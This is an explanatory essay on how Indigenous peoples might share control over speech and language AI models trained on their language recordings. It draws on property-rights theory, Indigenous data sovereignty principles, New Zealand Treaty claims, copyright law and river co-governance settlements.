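# Co-governance of AI systems built on Indigenous language and cultural data

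## Language data, AI models and the decisions to be shared

In co-governance of an AI system, an Indigenous people and another party, such as a company, a university or a state, share the authority to set the system's purposes and rules. The systems discussed here are speech recognition (speech to text), speech synthesis (text to speech), and language models that write or translate. Developers train them on recordings and writing. For an Indigenous language, this material may come from a handful of people who gave interviews or read a dictionary aloud, and developers have often used it without any decision by the people who speak the language. Tanner and Kerry (2025) note in *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* that NLLB-200, a Meta translation model covering 200 languages, often relies on machine-translated sentence pairs from across the internet. A developer can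 gather text this way without speaking to anyone in the community.

New Zealand and Canada already share authority over some rivers, lakes and lands with Indigenous peoples under settlements. A settlement is a negotiated agreement, usually with the force of law, that resolves a people's claims against the state (called "the Crown" in both countries). Some settlements created joint boards, such as New Zealand's Waikato River Authority. Others set up a guardianship body, which is a group of people or a board that acts for something treated as having no owner, such as a river. A community that wants decision rights over an AI model could use these bodies as templates. A decision right is the power to settle a question, such as who may use the model, in a way that binds the other parties. How well the templates fit depends on which decisions about the model need to be made.

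### From a recording to an application

Wardaman, a language of Australia's Northern Territory, had two full speakers in 2025. Francesca Merlan's fieldwork, part of a documentation project that began in 1976, produced 420 audio and video files of life stories, myths, histories and songs about particular places. In *WARDEN*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used part of that collection to build a system that transcribes Wardaman and translates it into English. Readers can use the paper to trace an elder's interview through every later step.

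The recording alone is of little use for this kind of training. Someone who knows the language has to write down what the elder said, align the text with the sound and translate it. This can take days for one hour of speech, a problem linguists call the transcription bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only files that already had aligned transcripts and translations. This left 98 recordings, which they divided into 956 samples of under 30 seconds each, about six hours in total. In the resulting labelled dataset, each sample is paired with the text that a correct system should produce.

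Six hours of recordings is far too little to train a speech recogniser from scratch, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser, on the Wardaman samples. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, to bring that output closer to the correct text. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the recordings. The file can be small. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*, Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026) trained a recogniser of about 1.2 gigabytes for Ikema, a language of Okinawa with about 1,300 speakers, in roughly ten hours on one graphics card.

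Developers usually report the quality of a recogniser as its word error rate: the number of wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words in the correct text. In one of the Wardaman examples the correct text has three words and the fine-tuned model got one of them wrong:

(1 wrong + 0 missing + 0 added) ÷ 3 = 33%

The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. For the same three words, Whisper without fine-tuning produced seven, none of them right. That makes three wrong words and four added ones, or a rate of 233%. Across the whole test, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 162% to 52%.

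Word error rate can understate how useful a speech recogniser is. Ikema, for example, has no settled word boundaries. Its best recogniser had a word error rate of about 65% in Roman script but got only 15% of characters wrong, and two human annotators who transcribed the same Ikema recording differed from each other on 46% of words. Both annotators still worked about a fifth faster when they started from the machine's draft, though the trial involved only those two people and one five-minute recording. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) reports a word error rate of 37.5% for an Amazonian language after training on even less data, 0.54 hours of speech, though only on isolated words and short utterances. A community can therefore build its own tool from a modest archive, but an outsider with a copy of that archive could build one too.

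Developers can make a model available in two ways. They can offer it through an API, a service that lets others use the model over a network without receiving its weights. The API's operator can refuse a customer, change the terms or switch the model off. Developers can also publish the weights for download, which the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* calls open weights, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Someone then builds the model into an application. For Ikema, this was a program in which linguists annotate recordings; elsewhere it might be a dictation tool or a synthetic voice for a school.

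Each step raises questions that somebody will settle, deliberately or by default.

| Stage | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Interview | Whether to record at all; which stories or songs to leave out; who keeps the recording |
| Transcript | Which spelling to use; who may read the text; who earns money for the work |
| Dataset | Which recordings go in; which names come out; who receives copies |
| Training | Who may train a model, starting from which existing model, and for what purpose |
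| Weights | Who holds the file; who may copy it or fine-tune it further |
| API or download | Who gets access, on what terms and at what price |
| Application | Which uses to allow; who answers for errors; who receives the income; when to retire the model |

Some of these decisions only appear technical. The Ikema team chose a spelling based on Japanese kana, which some speakers find hard to read, and Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge that when a language has no official writing system, a recogniser may favour one system over others. In Brazil, researchers from IBM and the University of São Paulo built a prototype writing assistant for Guarani Mbya, then paused it when concerns arose about exposing the language and culture online. For Nheengatu, another Brazilian language, researchers had trained models partly on Bible translations, mostly by colonial priests. They decided not to use that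 data in any deployed system without the community's explicit agreement. Tanner and Kerry, who report both cases, also describe a Meta programme that invites partners to contribute recordings and text for translation models. They find it unclear whether communities will be able to access the data afterwards.

The usual safeguard is free, prior and informed consent, which means that people agree without pressure, before the act, and knowing the relevant facts. Consent to training settles only one row of the table. In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) distinguish artists' consent to training from authority over the resulting model, which is the power to decide who may access, modify, deploy, redistribute or withdraw it. The same distinction applies to Indigenous language data. In their example, 15 British choirs agreed to let a model be trained on their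 recordings, but they do not decide who may adapt the model or what happens to it after the exhibition for which it was made. The Ikema project has a similar gap. Its speakers gave informed consent, and the project promises in its ethics statement to consult the community before any future public release of the dataset, but according to the same paper, the dataset and model are already public. The statement includes no terms for releasing the model.

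### Five rights, over a fishery and over a model

The decisions in the table are easier to allocate once they are sorted by kind. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) does this for shared resources, mainly fisheries, by separating five rights that the word "ownership" combines. Access and withdrawal are rights to use the resource, while management, exclusion and alienation are rights to make or transfer the rules under which others use it. The second column of the table below gives the paper's definitions, and the last two columns apply them to language data and to a model.

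| Right | In a fishery | Over language data | Over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter a defined physical property | Enter the archive, listen and read | Send requests to the model through an API or application |
| Withdrawal | Obtain the products, such as fish | Take copies away, including for training | Take away transcripts, translations or synthetic speech; with a download, the weights |
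| Management | Regulate internal use and improve the resource | Set rules for spelling, labelling, correction and permitted use | Set permitted uses; decide on fine-tuning, updates and retirement |
| Exclusion | Determine who has access and how that right may pass to others | Decide who may enter the archive or receive the dataset | Decide who may use the API or hold the weights |
| Alienation | Sell or lease the rights of management or exclusion | Sell or lease control of the archive | Sell or lease control of the model, for instance to a company |

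Schlager and Ostrom classify people by which of these rights they hold. Alaskan salmon fishers with a permit are authorised users because they may fish, and may even sell the permit, but the legislature and a commission make the rules. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, are claimants because they also decide among themselves where each crew may set its net, but not who may fish there. In Newfoundland, local committees run the lottery for cod-trap berths and admit only fishers from the community, which makes those fishers proprietors. Owners can also sell or lease their control, as the lobster fishers of Ascension Bay in Mexico do with their plots.

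A community that receives free use of a company's recogniser is an authorised user, even if the company calls the arrangement a partnership. If the community also decides what the model may be used for but has no say over who receives the weights, it is a claimant. Full ownership need not be the goal. A people who hold that no generation may sell the language might well prefer to be a proprietor, who has every right except alienation. Schlager and Ostrom found that proprietors often have enough reason to invest in a resource for the long term.

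An AI model, unlike a fishery, can be copied. *Logged out*, a paper on digital commons, warns that rules for physical resources do not transfer easily to data, because data can be in more than one place at once. A fisher takes only the catch, but someone who downloads a model's weights has a working copy of the whole resource and can fine-tune it or pass it on whatever the rules say. Members of a Turkish lagoon cooperative could keep outsiders out by patrolling their boundary and chasing off intruders, but copies of a model have no boundary to patrol.

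Hess and Ostrom (2005), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, adapted the scheme to digital collections by adding two rights, for a total of seven. These are contribution, the right to add content, and removal, the right to take out one's own items. Removal works for an archive but is much harder for a trained model, because deleting an elder's interview from the archive doesn't change the model's weights. Machine unlearning is a family of methods that aim to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model.

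### Who decides when the parties disagree

Knowing which rights exist leaves open how to share them, and the terms for sharing are loosely defined. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, has summarised research that uses "co-governance" for any formal, consensus-seeking process in which public agencies make decisions with "non-state stakeholders". Chris Finlayson, a former New Zealand minister for treaty negotiations, wrote in the NZ Herald that the word meant much the same as "co-management" and that local authorities kept control in nearly all cases. New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General (2016), in *Part 4: Working together*, distinguishes the two more clearly. Management concerns daily operations, governance concerns strategy, and co-governance gives decision-making authority to a body that combines official and community authority.

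These arrangements differ in who decides when the parties disagree. Suppose a company wants to license a speech recogniser to a call centre that will monitor its staff, and the community whose recordings trained the model objects. If the community has only a right to be consulted, the company must hear the objection but may still sign the contract. Co-management, the shared running of a resource under rules already in place, gives the community a seat on the committee that handles access requests and corrections. But if the existing rules allow commercial licences, the committee can only administer this one, and the community has to take its objection to whoever wrote the rules. Under co-governance, the joint body decides whether monitoring staff is an acceptable use, and the company cannot go ahead alone. Under sole control, the community can refuse the licence on its own.

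Co-governance therefore needs a rule for deadlock. The bodies that the Office of the Auditor-General reviewed mostly aim for consensus, but they differ on what happens if it fails. The joint board for Mauao, a mountain reserve, can then pass a resolution with a 75% majority. The Maungatautari Ecological Island Trust, which runs a wildlife sanctuary, decides by simple majority, and a tied motion fails. Decisions about Te Waihora, a lake, need a majority on each side, so either party can block them.

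Such rules favour the status quo. A blocked vote keeps an unreleased model from being released, but if the company is already selling the model, sales continue and the community's veto has very little effect. Much therefore depends on whether the joint body exists before the first release. Jones (2023), in *Co-Governance and the Case for Shared Decision Making*, argues that sharing decisions between Māori and the Crown makes them better informed, more legitimate and more durable. That is a reason to set up the joint body early, though it does not settle how many votes each side should have.

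### Indigenous data sovereignty

Many Indigenous organisations start from a stronger position than shared decision-making. They hold to Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that an Indigenous people should govern data from or about them. Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, express this in legal terms, saying that data should be subject to the laws of the people to whom they relate, wherever the data are stored.

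An early and influential statement of the idea came from Canada. In 1998 the steering committee of a First Nations and Inuit health survey drew up the principles now known as OCAP®, a registered trademark of the First Nations Information Governance Centre, whose page *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains them:

- Ownership: a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information.
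- Control: First Nations may seek control over every stage of research and information management that affects them.
- Access: they must be able to reach information about themselves wherever it is, and to decide who else may.
- Possession: they have physical control of the data.

The committee began with ownership, control and access, and added possession soon afterwards. The Centre describes possession as the mechanism by which a community can assert and protect its ownership. For an AI model, the equivalent is holding the weights and the machine that runs them. The Centre also stresses that OCAP is specific to First Nations and that each community may interpret it differently.

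The CARE principles have a wider reach. Indigenous and allied researchers drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018 to accompany FAIR, a set of standards for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles. Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples gain from the use of the data. Authority to control means that they set the rules for governing it. Responsibility means that those who work with the data must build respectful relationships and invest in the community's capacity. Ethics means that Indigenous peoples assess harms and benefits by their own values.

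CARE is less strict than OCAP about physical custody. Under CARE, when another institution holds the data, Indigenous peoples should set the protocols and be "actively involved" in decisions about stewardship, but a university could still keep the only copy. CARE also has no voting rule or remedy, and Carroll and colleagues call for more work on mechanisms. Both CARE and OCAP concern data, but Māori scholars have since extended their own data principles to algorithms, in a framework for what they call algorithmic sovereignty.

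This section uses some Māori terms because many of the precedents come from New Zealand. Te reo Māori is the Māori language. An iwi is a tribe or nation, and hapū are the groups within it. Tikanga is Māori law, custom and protocol. A taonga is something treasured that Māori have a duty to protect. The language is a taonga, and Brown and colleagues count Māori data as one too. They also report that New Zealand's universities have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data they hold, which leaves iwi unable to govern it in practice, whatever principles apply.

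Kaitiakitanga is guardianship under tikanga. The guardian, or kaitiaki, has authority, including the authority to refuse, and owes duties to the thing in their care and to later generations. None of Schlager and Ostrom's positions matches this role exactly. The closest is the proprietor, who can manage a resource and exclude others from it but cannot sell it. Unlike the proprietor of a fishing ground, however, a kaitiaki may not neglect the taonga in their care.

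## The legal and moral case for collective control, and its limits

A kaitiaki's authority comes from tikanga, which does not bind a software company in California. To bind such a company, a community needs reasons that outsiders can accept, and preferably a law. The usual argument is that a people holds its language in common, so it should also make the decisions about any speech or language model that developers build from recorded forms of that language.

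The first premise is true of every language. English speakers also hold English in common, but nobody proposes giving them a collective say over new chatbots. The case for treating an Indigenous language differently must rest on something else, most likely its history. In New Zealand, the Waitangi Tribunal investigates claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Its report on te reo Māori (Waitangi Tribunal, 1986) recorded the evidence of elders who had started school speaking only Māori and whose teachers punished them for using it, even in the playground. A state that suppressed a language owes that language's speakers something it does not owe speakers of English. The number of speakers also matters, because a widely used model could soon produce more Wardaman, including errors, than the language's two full speakers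 do.

The second premise holds more strongly for some models than for others. The Wardaman system depends on recordings from a very small community, which gives that community a strong claim over the fine-tuned weights. The system is a fine-tuned version of Whisper. According to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, of which 1,381 hours, or 0.2%, were in Māori. That share is too small to support a claim to control all of Whisper, though Māori could still claim a say in whether and how it transcribes their language.

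The conclusion also needs a usually unstated premise, that those who hold something in common should decide what others make from it. This is false as a general rule, since a farmer who sells wool has no say over the jumper made from it. But the farmer agreed to a sale, whereas elders who spoke to a fieldworker in the 1970s could not have agreed to an AI model, which nobody could have described to them. Their descendants will also live with the model's effects on the language. The argument works better if it rests on this missing consent and on who bears the consequences. It then supports strong control over a model built from a community's own archive, and weaker control over products less closely linked to the recordings.

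### The UN Declaration and Åhrén's sliding scale

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, with 143 states in favour. Article 31 comes closest to giving Indigenous peoples a right over an AI model. It recognises their right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, along with their intellectual property over them. Its examples include oral traditions and literatures, but not languages as such. Article 13 covers the right to revitalise, use and transmit languages, but does not mention control. Article 31 therefore applies more clearly to an archive of ancestral stories than to a list of everyday sentences.

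Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through those peoples' own representative institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. This would apply to a government drafting a copyright exception for AI training, but not to a company downloading recordings from the web. Lawyers disagree about whether the article gives Indigenous peoples a veto or only requires states to genuinely seek agreement.

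The Declaration is not a treaty, and a community cannot sue a developer under it. Its legal force is mostly indirect. Courts and UN bodies use it to interpret treaties that do bind states, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2021, Canada's Parliament passed an Act that requires the federal government to bring Canadian law into line with the Declaration. Some Indigenous governments can also make binding rules. Federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, according to Context, but not beyond them, and much language data is collected elsewhere.

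This leaves open how much say a people should have over a particular decision. The legal scholar Mattias Åhrén argues that self-determination within a state means being able to determine outcomes, not just take part in a process. Åhrén proposes a sliding scale, on which Indigenous peoples' influence over an outcome grows with its importance to their culture, society and way of life. Under this proposal, they would not necessarily have the last word on every decision.

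A speech model involves decisions at both ends of this scale. Whether a synthetic voice may imitate a dead elder or recite a ceremonial narrative is near the top, and a community's refusal should be final. The choice of graphics card is near the bottom, and the developer can make it alone. Licensing a speech recogniser to a call centre falls somewhere between, and the parties may well disagree about where. The scale doesn't settle that disagreement, and a company will tend to rate its own plans as minor, so an agreement would have to name who does the rating.

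### Te reo Māori as a taonga

New Zealand has the most developed legal finding about a language. In 1985 Huirangi Waikerepuru and a Wellington language society, Ngā Kaiwhakapūmau i te Reo, brought a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, known as Wai 11, asking for te reo Māori to become an official language. The Tribunal first had to decide whether the Treaty of Waitangi covered the language. In the English text, the Crown guaranteed Māori possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and "other properties". In the Māori text, it guaranteed tino rangatiratanga, which the Tribunal translated as "the fullness of control", over all their taonga (treasures). The Tribunal concluded that the language was plainly a taonga. It also read the guarantee as requiring the Crown to take active steps, not merely to leave speakers alone.

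This duty falls on the Crown, not on private developers. The Tribunal's recommendations are also generally not binding, and the Crown carried out the five from Wai 11 to varying degrees (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*). Parliament did make te reo Māori an official language in 1987 (Te Tai, *The WAI11 claim*).

The Wai 11 claim also sought wider use of Māori in courts, schools, broadcasting and government offices. The Tribunal reasoned that a language must be used to survive, and a developer could cite that reasoning to argue for releasing a free Māori speech recogniser to everyone. Wai 11 more firmly supports the argument that the state should help pay for Māori language technology. According to Mahelona, a Treaty claim over 4G radio spectrum has already funded speech recognition research at Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster.

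The Wai 262 claim dealt more directly with control. Six claimants lodged it in 1991 over the use of mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) and the plants, designs and cultural works connected with it. The Waitangi Tribunal responded in 2011 with *Ko Aotearoa tēnei*, a report on law and policy affecting Māori culture and identity. The Tribunal found that existing intellectual property law could not prevent non-Māori from misusing taonga works, such as carvings, songs and stories. It proposed an expert commission to hear objections to offensive public uses. It also proposed that commercial users of taonga works consult the kaitiaki (guardians) and, in some cases, obtain their consent. Works that only take inspiration from Māori sources would be protected only against offensive public use.

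The distinction would help with some of a model's outputs. A synthetic voice that tells an iwi's origin story for a paying audience would need the kaitiaki's agreement more often than one that reads out bus times. The model itself fits neither category well, since it can produce both kinds of output.

The Tribunal also declined to consider ownership of taonga, because it saw property and kaitiakitanga as different things. Anyon-Peters (2018) argues in *Protecting Taonga Works* that the proposed reforms do not adequately protect the relationship between kaitiaki and taonga, and that they leave the claimants' demand for rangatiratanga unmet.

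The law does not require the government to respond to the report. Officials discussed it internally between 2011 and 2017, but the government published no response. The programme Te Pae Tawhiti followed in 2019. In June 2025 its official web page, Te Puni Kōkiri's *Wai 262 Te Pae Tawhiti*, still listed as a priority setting up a system for mātauranga Māori based on partnership between Māori and the Crown. The page also records that the government moved away from the programme's original oversight arrangements during the COVID-19 pandemic. Scoop reported in 2023 that the claimants' representative group was drafting its own framework, Tiaki Taonga, and accompanying legislation. In October 2026, *Ko Aotearoa Inaiānei* (Houghton and Williams, 2026) brought together sixteen legal scholars to discuss who should protect Indigenous knowledge.

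Government policy on the Treaty has since become less favourable to such claims. Te Ao Māori News' *Waitangi Tribunal finds Crown breached Te Tiriti principles* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Tribunal found the Crown had breached Treaty principles by prioritising English in public services and restricting allowances for staff who use te reo Māori. RNZ's *Ngāi Te Rangi welcomes Waitangi Tribunal finding on government's te reo policies* (2025) traces those policies to the coalition agreement between two governing parties.

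In August 2026 the government rejected the Waitangi Tribunal's call to halt a review of Treaty clauses in legislation, including the Data and Statistics Act 2022 (Te Ao Māori News, *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty clause review*, 2026). Ministers were also considering an unpublished review of the Tribunal's functions (RNZ, *Unreleased review of Waitangi Tribunal sitting with ministers*, 2026). In September, *Mad End-of-Term Tiriti Dash* (Tukaki, 2026) reported three new bills aimed at Treaty references. A community that relies on a general Treaty clause for its say over a model could lose that say through an ordinary vote in Parliament. A contract or a settlement with its own statute would be harder to undo.

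### What copyright covers

Copyright binds private companies, but it protects only particular works and recordings. The table applies the usual rules, as found in New Zealand's Copyright Act 1994, to the materials that go into a speech model.

| Material | Does copyright cover it? | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recording of an elder | Yes | Whoever arranged the recording, often a university or broadcaster |
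| Story the elder composed | Yes, once recorded | The elder, then the elder's heirs |
| Story handed down for generations | Doubtful, for want of an identifiable author | Often nobody |
| Translation | Yes | The translator or the translator's employer |
| Dictionary | Yes for its wording and arrangement, no for the words themselves | The compiler or publisher |
| Words, grammar, pronunciation, style of speech | No | Nobody |

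The people with the most at stake therefore often hold the fewest rights. Copyright also expires, while a kaitiaki's duties pass from one generation to the next. In New Zealand, copyright in a written work ends fifty years after the author's death. Anyon-Peters points out that copyright can even work against kaitiaki, because an outsider who makes a new "original" from traditional material may be able to stop the kaitiaki of that material from using the new version commercially.

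Training a model involves copying recordings and texts into a dataset, which normally requires the copyright holder's permission. Text-and-data-mining exceptions remove that requirement. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two. Article 3 lets research organisations and heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and copyright holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, including for commercial purposes, unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved the right. If a university holds the copyright in a set of tapes, a community that objects to commercial training cannot reserve the right itself and must persuade the university to do so.

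Japan allows copying for data analysis without permission unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. The United States has no specific exception, so courts decide whether the copying was "fair use". In June 2025 two federal trial judges in California ruled in favour of Anthropic and Meta on training with books. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies, and the judge in the Meta case warned that other authors might win with better evidence of harm to their market. Australia's government ruled out an exception for text and data mining in October 2025, and New Zealand's Act was drafted without one. The lack of an exception has limited effect on recordings that are already online, because a company can copy them in a country with more permissive rules.

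Trial courts have also disagreed about whether a trained model is a copy. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, were not an infringing copy because they did not store the training images. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. Under the Munich ruling, the holder of copyright in an elder's story might have a claim if a model could reproduce it. Neither ruling would help a community if a model had only learned from its recordings how the language sounds.

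In May 2024, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a treaty on intellectual property, genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. The treaty recognises Indigenous peoples as sources of knowledge. It requires a patent applicant whose invention is based on a genetic resource to disclose the resource's country of origin. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge associated with such a resource, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided it, or declare that the source is unknown. The treaty needs fifteen ratifications to take effect.

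Suppose an elder's interview describes how to prepare a medicinal plant. Under WIPO's 2024 treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge, a drug company that based a patent on that passage would have to disclose where the knowledge came from. A developer that trained a recogniser on the same interview would have no duty under the treaty, which does not cover languages, stories, copyright or AI training. Even for patents, the treaty itself does not require consent or a share of the income. Traditional knowledge in general and cultural expressions were left to a WIPO committee, whose negotiations feature in *40 Years of Struggle* (2023), a history of Māori efforts to protect their cultural rights.

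### Data colonialism

Many Indigenous critics base their case more on morality than on existing law. They describe the collection of language data as a continuation of colonisation, often called data colonialism. They argue that outsiders take a resource without consent, process it elsewhere and sell the product back to the people it came from. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, told Context that data is "like our land and natural resources" and that peoples without sovereignty over it will be colonised again. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI researcher, said in the same article that companies have no legal obligation to pay communities for their data or give them access to it.

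*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison between companies that sell "sovereign" AI services and language models to governments and communities and the foreign oil companies that signed concessions giving them exclusive rights over land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The paper acknowledges an important difference: the oil companies were openly buying a resource, whereas AI companies present themselves as supplying one. It argues that this presentation can hide what AI companies take from their customers in return.

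The comparison with land is weaker when it comes to loss. A people that loses its land can no longer farm it, but it still has its recordings after others copy them. It does lose control over how others use them, possible income, and some of its authority over what counts as correct speech. It may also come to depend on a supplier that can raise prices or withdraw the service. These are good reasons to give the community a say over licences, payment and quality, but weaker reasons to let it prevent every outside use, because a harmless use takes nothing away from it.

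### Can anyone own a language?

The most common objection to collective control is that nobody owns a language. In 2006 Mapuche leaders in Chile took legal action against Microsoft, saying it had produced a version of Windows in their language, Mapudungun, without their permission. Several years later the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre asked the Wikimedia Foundation to remove Wikipedia's article on palawa kani, a language reconstructed from the remains of several Tasmanian languages. The foundation refused, arguing that copyright cannot cover an entire language. It was right about copyright law, and there are good reasons for the rule. If a group could own a language, it could forbid people to speak it or to criticise the group in it.

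A community can claim authority over some uses of its language without claiming to own it. Peter-Lucas Jones, the chief executive of Te Hiku Media, told Context that it is for Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori. A refusal would restrict a product but leave everyone free to speak the language. States already govern some things, such as radio spectrum, without treating them as ordinary property. They decide who may broadcast on which frequency, and a guardian's authority could work in a similar way. The lack of a property right still matters in practice, because the community then has to rely on a contract, a statute or physical possession of the recordings to refuse a use. Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga License, for instance, attaches conditions to access.

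Some critics think even a successful claim of this kind would concede too much. *Indigenous governance of cultural heritage* (2019) argues that co-management of heritage reduces a people's lands, laws and political order to a set of cultural objects. A seat on an AI company's language board could have the same effect if the state treated it as a substitute for wider authority. This risk is a reason to word an agreement so that it leaves other claims intact, though a community may still prefer a limited power now to a fuller one that nobody has offered.

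### Speakers who want open tools

Individual speakers may want things that their community's institutions refuse. A woman who grew up far from her people's territory might want a free dictation tool to practise with, but have no vote in the body that withholds it. In *Conceptualizing Indigenous self-determination as a value*, Kuokkanen (2022) talked to Indigenous women and found that self-determination has an individual dimension as well as a collective one. The women spoke of personal integrity and freedom from oppression. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects the right of individuals who belong to minorities to use their own language with other members of their group.

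Collective control is easiest to defend for shared archives and the models built from them. It should not extend to what people do with their own voices. If a speaker records herself and wants to give the files to an open project, her community can reasonably ask her to leave out restricted stories, but it has a much weaker claim to stop her from contributing at all. The same reasoning suggests giving members who live elsewhere access to the tools, and preferably a vote. Finding out how many speakers would prefer open release requires surveys and interviews, not legal argument.

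Restriction may also leave a small language with no technology. Delay does more harm when a language has only a few elderly speakers, and large companies have little reason to negotiate over a market of a thousand people. Jones himself told Context that generative AI can "absolutely assist" language revitalisation. In a 2012 report on Māori-language preschools, the Tribunal concluded that the survival of te reo Māori requires Māori and the Crown to collaborate, according to Scoop's *Waitangi Tribunal Report Released on the Kōhanga Reo Claim* (2012).

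However, communities can control their data without refusing all use of it. Te Hiku Media turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data and built its own speech recogniser. Running Wolf works with linguists and data scientists whom communities trust, and suggests data cooperatives that could pay communities and speed up research. A community that can build its own tool from a modest archive loses less by turning a company away.

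But the Wardaman team could manage with a small archive only because it started from Whisper, which OpenAI had trained on audio from the web. If every language community had been able to withhold its recordings, Whisper might have been worse for everyone, including the small communities that now build on it. A community can use a model while objecting to how the company gathered the training data, but the tools it builds on that model do not prove that open collection was unnecessary.

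### Who decides for the speakers

A company that accepts all these arguments still needs someone to negotiate with, and the community may have no agreed representative. Article 19 of the UN Declaration assumes that a people has its own representative institutions, and some peoples do. In Norway, Sámi voters elect a parliament, the Sámediggi, which represents Sámi throughout the country and has limited authority over language, culture and education, according to IRPP's *Indigenous Self-Determination in Northern Canada and Norway*. Inuit in Canada have mostly organised by territory, through land claims agreements and regional governments. Either kind of institution could appoint members to a board for a speech model, but if a language is spoken across several territories, those territories would need to reach an agreement first.

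The language society that led the Wai 11 claim probably could not have brought it alone, because the statute allowed claims only from Māori, and an incorporated society was, in the Waitangi Tribunal's words, "clearly not a Maori". The claim went ahead because the society's chairman, Waikerepuru, was also a claimant as an individual. The Tribunal was satisfied that support was broad, since speakers came from every major tribe and district. They agreed that te reo Māori should be an official language. A developer cannot infer from their agreement on that principle whether they would also agree on the price of a licence, or on whose dialect a synthetic voice should use.

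The lack of a single representative does not entitle a developer to proceed without asking anyone. A reasonable approach is to let each group decide only what it has a mandate to decide. The families and iwi whose elders appear in an archive can decide about a model trained on that archive, even if nobody can yet decide for every speaker of the language. They would have no authority to license a voice as the official voice of te reo Māori. Where several groups have a claim and cannot agree, it makes sense to withhold the model's weights for the time being, since a release cannot be undone. This period should have an end date, or the group that benefits from delay will have no reason to settle.

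## What natural-resource settlements grant on paper

Settlements over rivers, parks and wildlife also had to settle who may act for a people. Negotiators mostly did this by naming, in the text, the organisations that appoint a board's members. The texts also set out how members vote, what happens when they cannot agree, and which officials must follow their decisions. Boards that politicians and journalists describe in similar terms differ greatly on these points. The texts alone do not show how a board works in practice, since it can hold strong powers and rarely use them.

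### The Waikato River Authority

The Crown invaded the Waikato in 1863, sending armed steamers up the river, and in 1865 confiscated much of the surrounding land. Waikato-Tainui, one of the river's iwi, settled its land claim in 1995 but kept its claim to the river open. It settled the river claim with the Crown in deeds of 2008 and 2009, and the New Zealand Parliament enacted the settlement in the *Waikato-Tainui Raupatu Claims (Waikato River) Settlement Act 2010* (*raupatu* means confiscation). A companion statute, the *Ngati Tuwharetoa, Raukawa, and Te Arawa River Iwi Waikato River Act 2010*, covers three more of the river's peoples.

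The Waikato River Authority has ten members. Five iwi organisations appoint one each, and the Minister for the Environment appoints the other five, one on the recommendation of the regional council and another from names put forward by the district and city councils. The iwi's counterpart is therefore the minister rather than the regional council, although RNZ's *Legislation to protect and restore Waikato River passed* (2010) described the arrangement as co-governance by the regional council and iwi groups.

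Parliament took some care to keep the two sides equal. Each side has a co-chair, and a meeting needs at least three members from each. If an iwi seat is empty, the Crown must reduce its numbers at the meeting to match. An appointer can remove a member only for neglect, misconduct, bankruptcy or inability to do the job, so a minister cannot dismiss someone for siding with the iwi.

Members decide by consensus and never vote. A dispute they cannot settle goes to a minister and a person chosen by the iwi members. If those two agree on a solution, it becomes binding unless the Authority resolves the matter itself within 20 business days. If they have not agreed within 30 business days, they report that the dispute remains open, and the Act provides no further step. Any change therefore needs the agreement of both sides.

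The Authority's main instrument is the Vision and Strategy, a short document with 13 objectives and 12 strategies. One objective is water clean enough for people to swim in and take food from along the river's entire length. Another is that the river should not have to absorb further degradation. Many public bodies publish similar aims, but Parliament gave these a distinctive place in the planning system.

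Under the Resource Management Act 1991, the planning statute on which the settlement relies, councils write regional and district plans and grant permits, called resource consents. They normally have to follow national policy statements issued by ministers, but on the Waikato the Vision and Strategy prevails over any national policy statement that is inconsistent with it. The regional council had to insert the whole Vision and Strategy into its own policy statement and may not amend it, and local plans have to give effect to it. If a minister issued a national policy that tolerated more farm runoff than the swimming objective allows, councils on the Waikato would have to follow the objective.

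This override covers only the kinds of document on Parliament's list. Parliament has had to update the list, adding national planning standards in 2017 and wastewater and stormwater standards in 2025. A local rule that carries out the strategy overrides national environmental standards, a separate instrument, only if the rule is stricter. Officials acting under several other statutes need only have "particular regard" to the strategy, which means they must weigh it seriously but may still decide against it.

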